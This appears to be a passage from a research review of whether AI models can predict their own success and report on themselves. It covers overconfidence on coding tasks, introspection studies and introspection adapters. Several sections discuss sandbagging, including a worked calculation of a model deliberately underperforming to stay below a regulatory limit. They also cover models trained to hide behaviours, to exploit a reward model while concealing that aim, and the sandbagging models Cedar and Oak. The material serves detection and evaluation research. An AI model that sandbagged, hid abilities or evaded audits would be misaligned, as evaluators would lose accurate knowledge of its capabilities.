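The instructions could have affected the results. They told the models that the test measured their forecasts, not their success, "though please try your best". If this led a model to put less effort into the repair, it would have failed more often and looked more overconfident.

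The benchmark has since proved unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If a faulty test rejected a correct solution that the model had said was probably right, the study would have counted the model as overconfident. Some of the measured overconfidence may therefore be due to faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Neither flaw affects the first two experiments, which used different tasks.

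### Later tests with newer models

The newest models in the study by Barkan and colleagues are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about slightly newer models, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software repairs. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the repair, the second copy could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch and was asked either just to give the probability that the patch was correct or to look for bugs first.

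| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate after plain review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the repair | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after plain review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After a plain review, all three models still overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Gemini's average forecast before the repair was 99 per cent, so its forecasts could differ very little between likely successes and likely failures.

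The estimates made before the repair ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after a plain review, even though the reviewer had more information. With 100 tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance for each model, and even Claude's AUROC of 0.64 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.49 to 0.78. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. In one task, the model estimated a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand because it would have to know an exact setting in the Chromium browser engine without looking it up. After reading a neat patch, it raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

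Looking for bugs lowered the estimates but didn't necessarily improve them. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), and a simple statistical correction of its original estimates would have calibrated them better. Claude's fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, which suggests that it was finding real faults, although the difference could be due to chance.

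Confidence usually fell during the repair, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite in the Sonnet models. After three-quarters of the work, Claude's average estimate was 17 per cent, 10 points below its true success rate. These lower estimates were no more informative than the earlier ones, with an AUROC of 0.52. The set-up probably explains part of the difference from the Sonnet results, because a separate copy of Claude was reading the record for signs of confusion. Falling confidence alone would not give an evaluator a good reason to stop the attempt.

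Research tasks that involve long searches seem to present the same difficulty. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with signals based on the probabilities they assign to their words and on the consistency of their answers. It concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks. Agents often abandon a line of search, so their early confidence may concern an approach they don't end up using.

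The evidence is more encouraging for questions about knowledge. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, finds that recent leading models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and act on it, though how well they do this depends on the type of knowledge and the format of the question.

The most recent results on success forecasts concern command-line tasks, such as configuring a server. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared the large open model GLM-5.2 with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen with further training on such tasks. For each task, each model gave one forecast from the description alone, then made 32 separate attempts, which give a much better estimate of the true chance of success than a single pass or fail.

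| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easier benchmark | 72.8% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| Overconfidence, easier benchmark | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Success rate, harder benchmark | 62.3% | 31.5% | 21.6% |
| Overconfidence, harder benchmark | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

Adding the overconfidence to the success rate gives the average forecast. On the easier benchmark, this is about 86 per cent for GLM, 77 for Tmax and 80 for Qwen. On the harder one, it is about 77, 56 and 63. On both benchmarks, Qwen gave higher forecasts than Tmax but solved fewer tasks, so anyone choosing between the two small models by their forecasts would have picked the weaker one.

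Suvarna and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. On the easier benchmark it was 0.21 for GLM and 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. The small models did worse than they would have by forecasting 50 per cent every time, which scores at most 0.25. If GLM had forecast its average success rate of 72.8 per cent for every task, it would have scored about 0.20, slightly better than its actual score, but nobody knows that average until the model has attempted the tasks.

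None of these three studies includes the leading models of autumn 2026. *AgentTime* (2026) does, but it asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long they would take on 222 tasks, not whether they would succeed. Most of their forecasts were too long, including 83 per cent of Sol's. The median forecast was 15 minutes for each model, but the median time taken was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Forecasts of time seem to reflect the task more than the model's speed. The results also show that these models don't overrate themselves in every respect.

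### What overconfidence does to a chosen score

Overconfidence could make sandbagging easier to detect. Suppose a model solves half the questions on a test when it tries but predicts it will solve 90 per cent, and it aims for a score of 35 per cent to stay below a regulatory limit. If it can't see the questions in advance, it might try 39 per cent of them and deliberately fail the rest, since 39 per cent of 90 is about 35. Because it solves only half of those it tries, it scores about 19 per cent, which may be low enough to attract attention.

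*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* makes this calculation with real forecasts. A simulated Claude Opus 4 that aimed for GPT-4.1's score on BigCodeBench would have scored well below much weaker models. Every model fell far short of the target, both with a strategy in which it saw the whole test beforehand and with one in which it didn't.

The researchers calculated these scores from the forecasts and did not ask any model to sandbag. The effect also disappears if the model can solve every question, so a test needs some very hard ones. A model could correct for its overconfidence if it had learned about it, or if a person with its past results helped. The argument would give a developer some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, but the developer would have to repeat it for each new model.

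### How well people judge their own abilities

People aren't especially good at judging their own abilities either. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies, on abilities from languages and sport to medical skills. The average correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their measured performance was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlations in the separate meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

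The correlation between people's estimates of their own intelligence and their measured intelligence is similar. Freund and Kasten's *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* pooled 154 results from 41 studies of such estimates, and a later analysis of 98 studies with more than 54,000 people found a correlation of 0.31.

We can roughly compare this with the figures for models by counting the better half of performers as successes. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, close to the results for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 before a repair. But the human figure measures whether people who rate themselves higher perform better than other people, while the figure for a model measures whether it can rank tasks by its own chance of success. A person could misjudge how they compare with others and still be good at predicting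 which tasks they will succeed at.

In a closer comparison, which Barkan and colleagues cite, people and language models answered the same trivia questions and interpreted the same hand-drawn pictures. The models were usually about as good as the people, or better, at telling which ones they would get right and which they would get wrong. There are no comparable human results for the long programming tasks in Barkan and colleagues' own study, because collecting them would have been too expensive.

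The research on people also suggests when to trust a self-estimate. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings matched performance more closely when people rated a specific skill, when the performance measure was objective, and when tasks were familiar or simple. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think* attributes part of this to feedback. Someone speaking a foreign language soon finds out whether others understand, but people seldom hear how well they read body language. A programming task with an automatic test is specific and objectively measured, yet models still forecast their success on it poorly, perhaps because they usually begin each task without a record of how they did on earlier ones.

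Other people sometimes predict a person's results better than that person does, according to *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of research on health, education and work. Similarly, an evaluator who has a model's past scores may predict its results better than the model does.

### Using forecasts alongside scores

Forecasts can't replace a score because they can be too high or too low overall, and correcting them requires results. A correction based on one set of tasks may not hold for a different kind of task, as Kadavath and colleagues showed with forecasts trained on trivia questions. If nobody has let the model attempt a dangerous task, there are no results on which to base a correction.

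Agreement between models doesn't make their forecasts reliable. When the three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues forecast in advance whether a repair would pass or fail, they agreed in 87 per cent of tasks. Only 13 per cent of those shared forecasts were correct.

Forecasts can help an evaluator decide which results to investigate. Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88 per cent chance of success on a task that involved checking login tokens over a web connection, then failed all 32 attempts. We can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate under those conditions is below 9 per cent. A gap this large between forecast and result justifies looking for a broken tool or a faulty scoring program. GLM-5.2 also forecast 88 per cent, used the same software and solved the task 26 times out of 32, so the task clearly works and Qwen's failure is probably real. If GLM had also failed every time, the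 scoring program would have been the first thing to inspect.

A fixed cut-off, such as investigating every failure with a forecast above 70 per cent, would work badly for many models. Kaddour and colleagues found that 62 per cent of all estimates for failed repairs were at or above that level. Sorting the failures by forecast and starting at the top makes more sense. If a task that failed because of a fault in the test resembles the tasks the model solved, its chance of ranking above a genuine failure is roughly the AUROC, which is 62 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, compared with 50 per cent for reading the transcripts in random order. The forecasts cost very little, so even this small improvement is worthwhile, but an evaluator who reads only the first few transcripts will still miss many of the faults.

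## Whether a self-report is about the system that gives it

A model may forecast its results fairly well from general knowledge of which tasks are hard for language models, without knowing anything about itself. Such a forecast can still help an evaluator decide which failures to look at first. But general knowledge is most likely to mislead when the system differs from others, for instance because its developer trained it on unusual data or because it is hiding an ability. The evaluator then needs a report based on privileged self-knowledge, meaning knowledge a system has of itself that an outside observer with the same information lacks. Researchers test for it by comparing a system's self-report with an observer's prediction, and the result depends heavily on which observer they choose.

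### Models that predict their own answers

The main evidence that a model's self-report can be about the model itself comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). *Looking Inward* defines a model as knowing a fact about itself through introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. In one example, a model says "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". This could be introspective, but it probably isn't if the training data contained many corrections of the model's multiplication, because another model could infer the weakness from them.

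The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own future answers. In one task, a model is given the start of a number sequence, such as 1, 4, 6, and predicts whether its next number would be odd or even. In a separate conversation, the same model continues the sequence, which shows whether the prediction was right. The questions concern a property of the answer, such as its second character, because a model asked for the whole answer could just answer the original question instead of predicting. The researchers did not allow any written reasoning.

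Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same kind of examples. Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's answers, although GPT-4o is generally more capable and had seen just as many examples of Llama's behaviour.

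In another experiment, researchers changed a trained model's behaviour with further fine-tuning that included no questions about the model itself. The model's predictions about itself followed its new behaviour. If it had only memorised a description of itself during the earlier training, it would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

The advantage was limited to simple tasks. The models could not predict properties of a long answer, such as a story, and even after training, GPT-4o did no better than the simple guesser on the third word of its output. The training also did not help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model. A further limitation for capability evaluation is that a model may correctly predict which answer it would choose without being able to predict whether that answer is correct.

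### Whether similarity explains the advantage

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o may be a poor stand-in for Llama, because the two models differ in their training data and in many other ways. No other model is as similar to Llama as Llama itself, and that alone could explain why it predicts itself best. An identical twin can probably guess your choices better than a stranger can, without reading your thoughts. A fair test would compare Llama's predictions about itself with a near-copy's predictions about Llama.

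Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a small point of grammar. For each pair, the researchers calculated a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They also asked the model about the sentences, for example which of the two was better English, and calculated its preference from the probabilities it gave to the possible replies. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities more closely than they match a near-copy's.

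Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Every model beat chance at picking the grammatical sentence, whether measured by its replies or by the probabilities it assigned, so the models evidently understood the questions. A model's replies matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. An experiment on which of two words better continues a text led to the same conclusion.

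These models had no training in self-prediction, and the questions were about language, so the result doesn't refute what Binder and colleagues found after training. But it does mean that requiring a model to predict itself better than a different model does is too easy a test. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. He attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts, but doesn't think the results show a model observing its own processing. An evaluator could still use such predictions, because a model that runs a question through its own machinery may reveal something about itself without observing anything.

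There is also some evidence of an advantage without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models four tasks:

- predict a particular word of their own reply
- predict their decision on an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- work out which of five wordings of a question had produced their answer
- write clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of the same model to guess

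Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). But the researchers compared each model with an average of other models. A model resembles itself more than it resembles that average, so the objection about similarity still applies.

In their most interesting result, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, what it would decide about ethical dilemmas after reasoning, and its predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. This may be foresight, or the request to predict may just have made the model consider each dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues examined a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and found that the request spread the model's attention more widely over the text. Imposing this wider pattern on the model's immediate answers reproduced about 24 per cent of the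 shift that the request caused.

### The same question about AI in general

Another way to test a self-report is to ask the model the same question about AI assistants in general. For example, a researcher asks a model how often it would give in to a mistaken user, then asks how often a capable AI assistant would. If the second answer predicts the model's behaviour just as well as the first, the self-report gave the researcher no information specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) applied this generic-subject control to nine evaluations and fifteen prediction methods in *Strangers to Themselves*.

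Eight of the nine evaluations concern conduct, including demographic bias, lying under pressure, blackmail, and breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer. The ninth measures ability through accuracy on exam questions in different subjects. Six of the twelve model entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

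Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving in to users, each condition is an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often a model dropped a correct answer after the user insisted on a different one. A useful prediction is higher for the subjects in which the model gives in more often. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, and a model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored 0. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0 in the test of giving in because it predicted that its own rate would be 0 per cent for every subject.

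The researchers wrote down their thirteen main claims before scoring the final predictions. Nine held as written, one held in part and three failed. The table gives the average correlations for the most informative methods.

| Basis of the prediction | All evaluations | Ability only |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description, question about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
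| Choice between two situations, question about itself | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| The model's past results, question about itself | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| The same past results, read by another model | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Exact test items, question about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact test items, question about AI in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

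Plain self-report was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.04. Showing a model the exact items raised this to 0.24, but asking the same question about AI in general gave 0.28, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, made better predictions from a model's past results than the model itself did.

A model asked about AI in general might imagine what it would do itself, in which case the two questions would give equally good predictions even if the model had self-knowledge. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. When the models were shown the exact items, their answers about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If the answers had drawn on private self-knowledge, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

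Self-predictions made with the exact items added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted, with a partial correlation of 0.12. Most of this gain came from the tests of demographic bias and giving in to users. It could come from self-knowledge, or from a careful reading of the items that the other models' results happened not to reflect.

The self-reports of frontier models were not clearly better than those of smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out some improvement. The study finished collecting data before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

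### Why the result says less about ability

On the ability test, plain self-report scored 0.06, self-prediction with the exact items scored 0.43, and the average results of other models scored 0.83. Other models' results are therefore the best guide to which subjects a model will do badly on, and there is little need to ask the model itself.

The reason is that models largely agree on which subjects are hard, which leaves little for self-knowledge to explain. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

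1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's results and the average results of the others, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the errors in measurement. If r were 0.83 and c were 0.85, for example, the share would be about 0.05. Their estimate for the ability test is about 0.04.

Only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in ability was specific to a model, so even perfect knowledge of its own peculiarities could hardly have shown up on this test. The failure to find self-knowledge is much more informative about conduct. In the test of whether models broke the airline's rules, about 97 per cent of the variation was specific to a model, and plain self-report still scored only 0.01, though that figure is based on just seven conditions per model.

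Most of the conduct tests, such as the one on lying, require a model to predict only its own response, but the ability test also requires it to predict whether that response will be right. The ability scores are averages over 20 questions in each subject, so they can't show whether a model could identify the particular questions it would fail.

In a preliminary round, the researchers asked six models about one another by name, giving them only descriptions of the exam subjects. The other five models all ranked Llama-3.3-70B's stronger and weaker subjects more accurately than Llama did, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.50 compared with its own 0.07. When the models could see the exact questions, their forecasts about another model matched their own results (0.28) better than that model's (0.21). A model seems to start solving a question when it reads it, and any difficulty it has then affects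 its forecast, even when the forecast is about another model. A forecast can therefore contain information about the forecaster even when the wording is generic. The effect was small, and on the ability test it had almost disappeared in the final data.

Other models' results are a good guide to a model's abilities only if that model is typical. They would still correctly predict that a model hiding its knowledge of chemistry could do well in the subject, but neither they nor a self-report based on general knowledge would reveal an ability that no other model has. The study included no model with such an ability, so it leaves open whether a self-report could ever reveal one.

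### Flattery and moving targets

Putting "you" in the question changed the answers but didn't make them more specific to the model. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI in general. The difference was 9 points when they could see the exact items. On the ability test, where a high rate is favourable, they put themselves 7 points above AI in general when given a description and 2 points above when given the items. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

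Models can rate themselves above AI in general and still underestimate their own accuracy. Working only from a description, they underestimated their accuracy in the exam subjects by 8 points when asked about themselves and by 15 when asked about AI in general. When they could see the exact questions, they overestimated it by 7.

Models often seem to answer "Would you?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and questions about AI in general with an estimate of how often something happens. In one comparison, 72 per cent of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, against 49 per cent of the answers about AI in general. More explicit questions made the denials worse. On a test of exploiting a scoring rule, one Gemini model's average answer fell from 75 per cent to zero when the question described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points.

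The same could happen with questions about dangerous abilities, if a model treats them as questions about willingness. The study didn't include such questions, and it isn't obvious which answer would make a model look better, since skill usually counts in its favour but misuse doesn't.

Training a model on its own record to improve its self-reports also changes the behaviour it is supposed to describe. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict how much their answers depended on whether they had to say "yes" or "no" to agree. The training changed this tendency in all four, and about five times as much in Llama-3.3-70B as in Gemma-4-31B. A developer therefore has to measure the behaviour again after the training, because comparing the trained model's reports with the old measurements partly tests how well it describes the model as it was before.

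Training Llama to predict its own single answers better did not improve its knowledge of its general tendencies. The training, similar to that used by Binder and colleagues, raised its accuracy on single answers from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its wider behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Checks against a model's internal activity

Researchers who change a model's internal activity know what a correct report of that change would be. Lindsey took the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, added it to a model's activity, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), the models sometimes detected the change and occasionally named the concept, with no false alarms in 100 trials where no pattern was added. But later work by other groups found that models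 detect a change far more reliably than they identify it, that the change can make them more likely to answer "yes", and that they can't reliably distinguish a change in their internal state from a change in their input.

Ferrara looked for the same ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He gave them questions from ordinary benchmarks, altered the models' internal activity in some runs but not others, and then asked the models whether their computation had changed. A model that always said yes would seem to detect every alteration, so he scored how well the answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score (AUROC) was 0.5007, and guessing would score 0.5. The true figure is very unlikely to be above 0.5015.

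Probes that read the internal activity of two of the models nevertheless detected the alterations with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. A model that Ferrara had fine-tuned to report such alterations classified all 200 test runs correctly, so the test could register a true report. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration (AUROC 0.647). Asking for a number may therefore recover information that a yes-or-no answer loses, although only one model showed this.

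Ferrara doesn't extend his conclusion to larger models, and Lindsey's positive results came from much more capable ones. Ferrara's comparison of all eight models also used only two questions from each benchmark. Still, his results are a clear reason not to assume that a model can report whatever its internal activity contains.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) examined states that arise in ordinary conversation. In 100 conversations with each of eight models, they asked the model after every reply to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They also used probes to measure patterns of activity linked to the same four words, whether or not the model feels anything. They read the probes during the reply before the rating question and again as the model began to answer that question.

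The ratings were only weakly related to the model's activity before it read the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive relation, the probe scores from before the question explained only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while those from after it explained 13.6 per cent. Reading the question moved the probe scores by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far. The ratings therefore mostly reflect the model's state after it read the question.

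A model's rating of its own internal state doesn't describe that state very precisely. When Martorell and Bianchi changed a model's activity along the direction of a probe, the rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models do use this information. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probe for any other state in only 9 of the 32. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did no better. Similarly, if an evaluator interviews a model after a capability test and asks how hard it tried, the answer may reflect the interview more than the test.

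A model can report on itself accurately without being trained to. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden random preferences, such as how much a washing machine's noise matters compared with its price. The model learned only from the choices, and because the preferences were random, it could not have worked them out from general knowledge.

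| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Match between its choices and the hidden preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Match between its stated preferences and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The earlier version could do the task well but could hardly describe how it did it. The difference seems to come from where the network stores the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed, layer by layer, what the model had learned, and found that the later version held the preferences five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough that the parts of the network that put things into words could use them. When they trained a smaller, 40-layer model but let only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers change, its reports became much more accurate.

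Researchers measured how much each part of a model's network contributed to making a choice and to describing it. In 32 models that gave accurate reports, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in 32 matched models that chose just as well but gave inaccurate reports. An evaluator might eventually use such a measure to judge a report that can't be checked against behaviour. So far, it has worked on average in one narrow task, and it requires access to the model's weights.

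### From momentary states to abilities

An injected concept is present in a model's activity while the model answers, but a success rate is a pattern across many attempts and depends on tools, time and luck. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect a model's words to something already present while it processes a prompt, but that no single pass through the network contains a rate across many situations. They haven't tested this hypothesis directly.

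If they are right, we can infer little about one kind of report from success in the other. A model that detected every injected concept might still misjudge how many of 100 software repairs it would complete. The models that Ferrara tested detected nothing, but they might still make useful forecasts from the length and subject of a task. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) describes models learning to report which internal components handled a particular word, but even that ability would not give a model a record of its past successes.

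Judging whether it knows a fact is closer to reporting a momentary state for a model. When a model judges whether it knows a country's capital, it may already be retrieving the name, so some of the relevant information is available as it answers. This could explain why models judge their factual knowledge better than their chances on long tasks. It would also fit Kadavath and colleagues' finding that two models of similar ability each predicted their own success somewhat better than the other's.

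Sandbagging may also leave a momentary trace, since a model that holds back on a question has to do something different while answering it. Tan and colleagues found such a trace in small models they had made to underperform. A model might be unable to report the trace, as with the alterations in Ferrara's experiment, or it might choose not to. Either way, a probe could detect the trace if the evaluator had access to the model's activity and examples of honest answers for comparison.

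## Training models to report on themselves

A model may fail to report a fact about itself because it can't put the fact into words or has learned to deny it. Training might help with both problems. After fine-tuning, Ferrara's model correctly reported every change to its internal activity, but Ferrara knew the right answers in advance. An evaluator needs accurate reports about things nobody has labelled.

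### An add-on that describes what a model has learned

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviour it acquired in fine-tuning. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, published the method in April. It has five steps:

1. Take one base model (Llama 3.3 70B in the main experiments) and fine-tune separate copies to behave in known ways. One copy adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling, another plays down fire risks, and another answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password. The researchers made 682 copies in eight categories.
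2. Write a first-person description of each copy's behaviour.
3. Train a single add-on across the copies. At each step, attach it to several of them, ask a general question such as whether they have any unusual characteristics, and adjust the add-on so that each copy's answer moves closer to its own description. The copies themselves don't change.
4. Collect reports from copies left out of the third step, have another model score their accuracy, and train the add-on to favour accurate reports over invented ones.
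5. Attach the finished add-on to an unfamiliar copy of the same base model and ask it the same kind of question.

The add-on was not trained on the unfamiliar copy, so a correct and specific report must draw on something in that copy, unless it is a lucky guess based on the training examples. On Qwen3-14B, a minimal add-on confined to one layer did 69 per cent as well as the full version. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the information is already inside the model and that a small addition is enough to bring it into the model's answers. They don't claim that this is introspection in the sense used by Binder and colleagues.

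They tested the adapter on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 versions of Llama. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and was also trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questions a model, with or without extra tools, then makes ten guesses about its behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, 53 per cent with the next-best tool, and 44 per cent with the best tool that reads a model's internal activity. The adapter drew at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models, but the investigator still had to tell the correct descriptions from the wrong ones.

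A harder case was a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that aim. It had 52 behaviours that served the aim. Across 100 questions, it reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported that it was trying to get a high score from the reward model, so an auditor would have learned about some of the behaviours but not the aim behind them.

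The adapter also produced incomplete reports on nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues had another program condense 100 reports from each model into five guesses. On average, the guesses included the hidden behaviour in 57.8 per cent of runs. The reports revealed that the models would answer harmful requests but did not mention the cipher. When an ability appears only with certain prompts, a report like this would give an evaluator reason to keep looking but would not show which prompts to use.

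### Two models known to be sandbagging

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on Cedar and Oak, the two sandbagging models that the blue team had struggled to identify in the auditing game. For this test, they used a version of the adapter whose training had included password-locked models.

With the adapter attached, Cedar and Oak did not describe what they were doing. They typically said they would answer some category of question, such as current events, incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password, which was the pattern in the adapter's training examples. In fact, Cedar sandbagged on many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. Oak also often reported the odd habits the red team had given it as a distraction.

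The researchers therefore switched to a looser measure. They counted every response that included a claim of deliberate underperformance, suppressed ability or a password lock, even if the details were wrong. Such claims appeared in 33.0 per cent of responses from Cedar and Oak, compared with 15.8 per cent for the AuditBench models, which have other faults but don't sandbag. A few responses described sandbagging in general, which none of the training examples had done.

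A claim of sandbagging was about 2.1 times as common from the sandbagging models as from the others. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model is sandbagging. One such claim would raise it to

(0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19,

or about 19 per cent. Asking 100 questions would measure that model's rate of claims more precisely. But to interpret the rate, the evaluator needs to know how much it varies among models that aren't sandbagging, and the study can't say much about that. It had two sandbaggers and no benign model of the same kind to use as a control. Shenoy and colleagues also warn that Cedar and Oak may resemble the adapter's training models in some way unrelated to sandbagging, such as their style of response.

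The result is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it can't show that the model is sandbagging. It is still more than the blue team learned by questioning the same models, though the comparison isn't quite fair. Shenoy and colleagues knew which models were sandbagging, and they chose the looser measure because the reports didn't match the truth. An evaluator who saw a rate of 33 per cent could then train the model on a demonstration of the tested task, which restored the hidden performance of both Cedar and Oak.

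### Reports of behaviour that isn't there

A model with an adapter often reports behaviours it doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to the original Llama model, which had none of the implanted behaviours, many of the model's reports repeated examples from the adapter's training.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found the same problem in an outside test of fine-tuned models, reported in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They used eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The table gives four of the results.

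| Hidden behaviour | Questions that revealed it with the adapter |
|---|---|
| Adds French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 100% |
| Answers entirely in French after a secret code | 0% |
| Formats the answer as a computer terminal session when the prompt contains a personal aside | 100% |
| Rephrases word-counting tasks as requests for cooperation | Near 0% |

Two behaviours involving French gave opposite results. In the two cases where the adapter failed, at least 99 per cent of the responses confidently described some other behaviour. An auditor would have known from a blank answer that the tool wasn't working, but these answers would have led them to search for the wrong thing.

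The adapter's success also depended on how the model was trained. For the first behaviour in the table, changing only the fine-tuning settings reduced the adapter's success rate from near-perfect to almost zero. An auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained therefore can't tell beforehand whether the adapter will work on it.

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate add-on for each model from the data used to fine-tune it. They record the model's internal activity on that data and on ordinary text, and take the difference between the two averages. They then train the add-on to keep this pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself, and include a term in the training objective to keep the answers in coherent English. Across the eight models, the average success rate was 66 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the introspection adapter. The share of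 responses that described an invented behaviour fell from 59 to 29 per cent, although independent raters found a smaller improvement.

Such an add-on might merely summarise the fine-tuning data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by making an add-on for each of five stages in training a model to switch into French. The answers revealed the behaviour for at most 8 per cent of questions before the model had properly learned to switch, and for more than half afterwards. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned, at least for this one behaviour.

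The developers of a competing method produced these results, using a model much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. However, the cooperation example came from the same released collection of behaviours as the adapter's training data, so the adapter should have had an advantage there. The new method needs the fine-tuning data, including examples that contain the trigger. It therefore suits a developer who wants to know what a particular dataset taught a model, but is little help to an evaluator who doesn't have the data.

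Asking narrower questions may reduce the number of invented reports. In a further experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the adapter's training, and models then judged with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether they had a given behaviour. However, evaluators can only ask about behaviours they have already thought of.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

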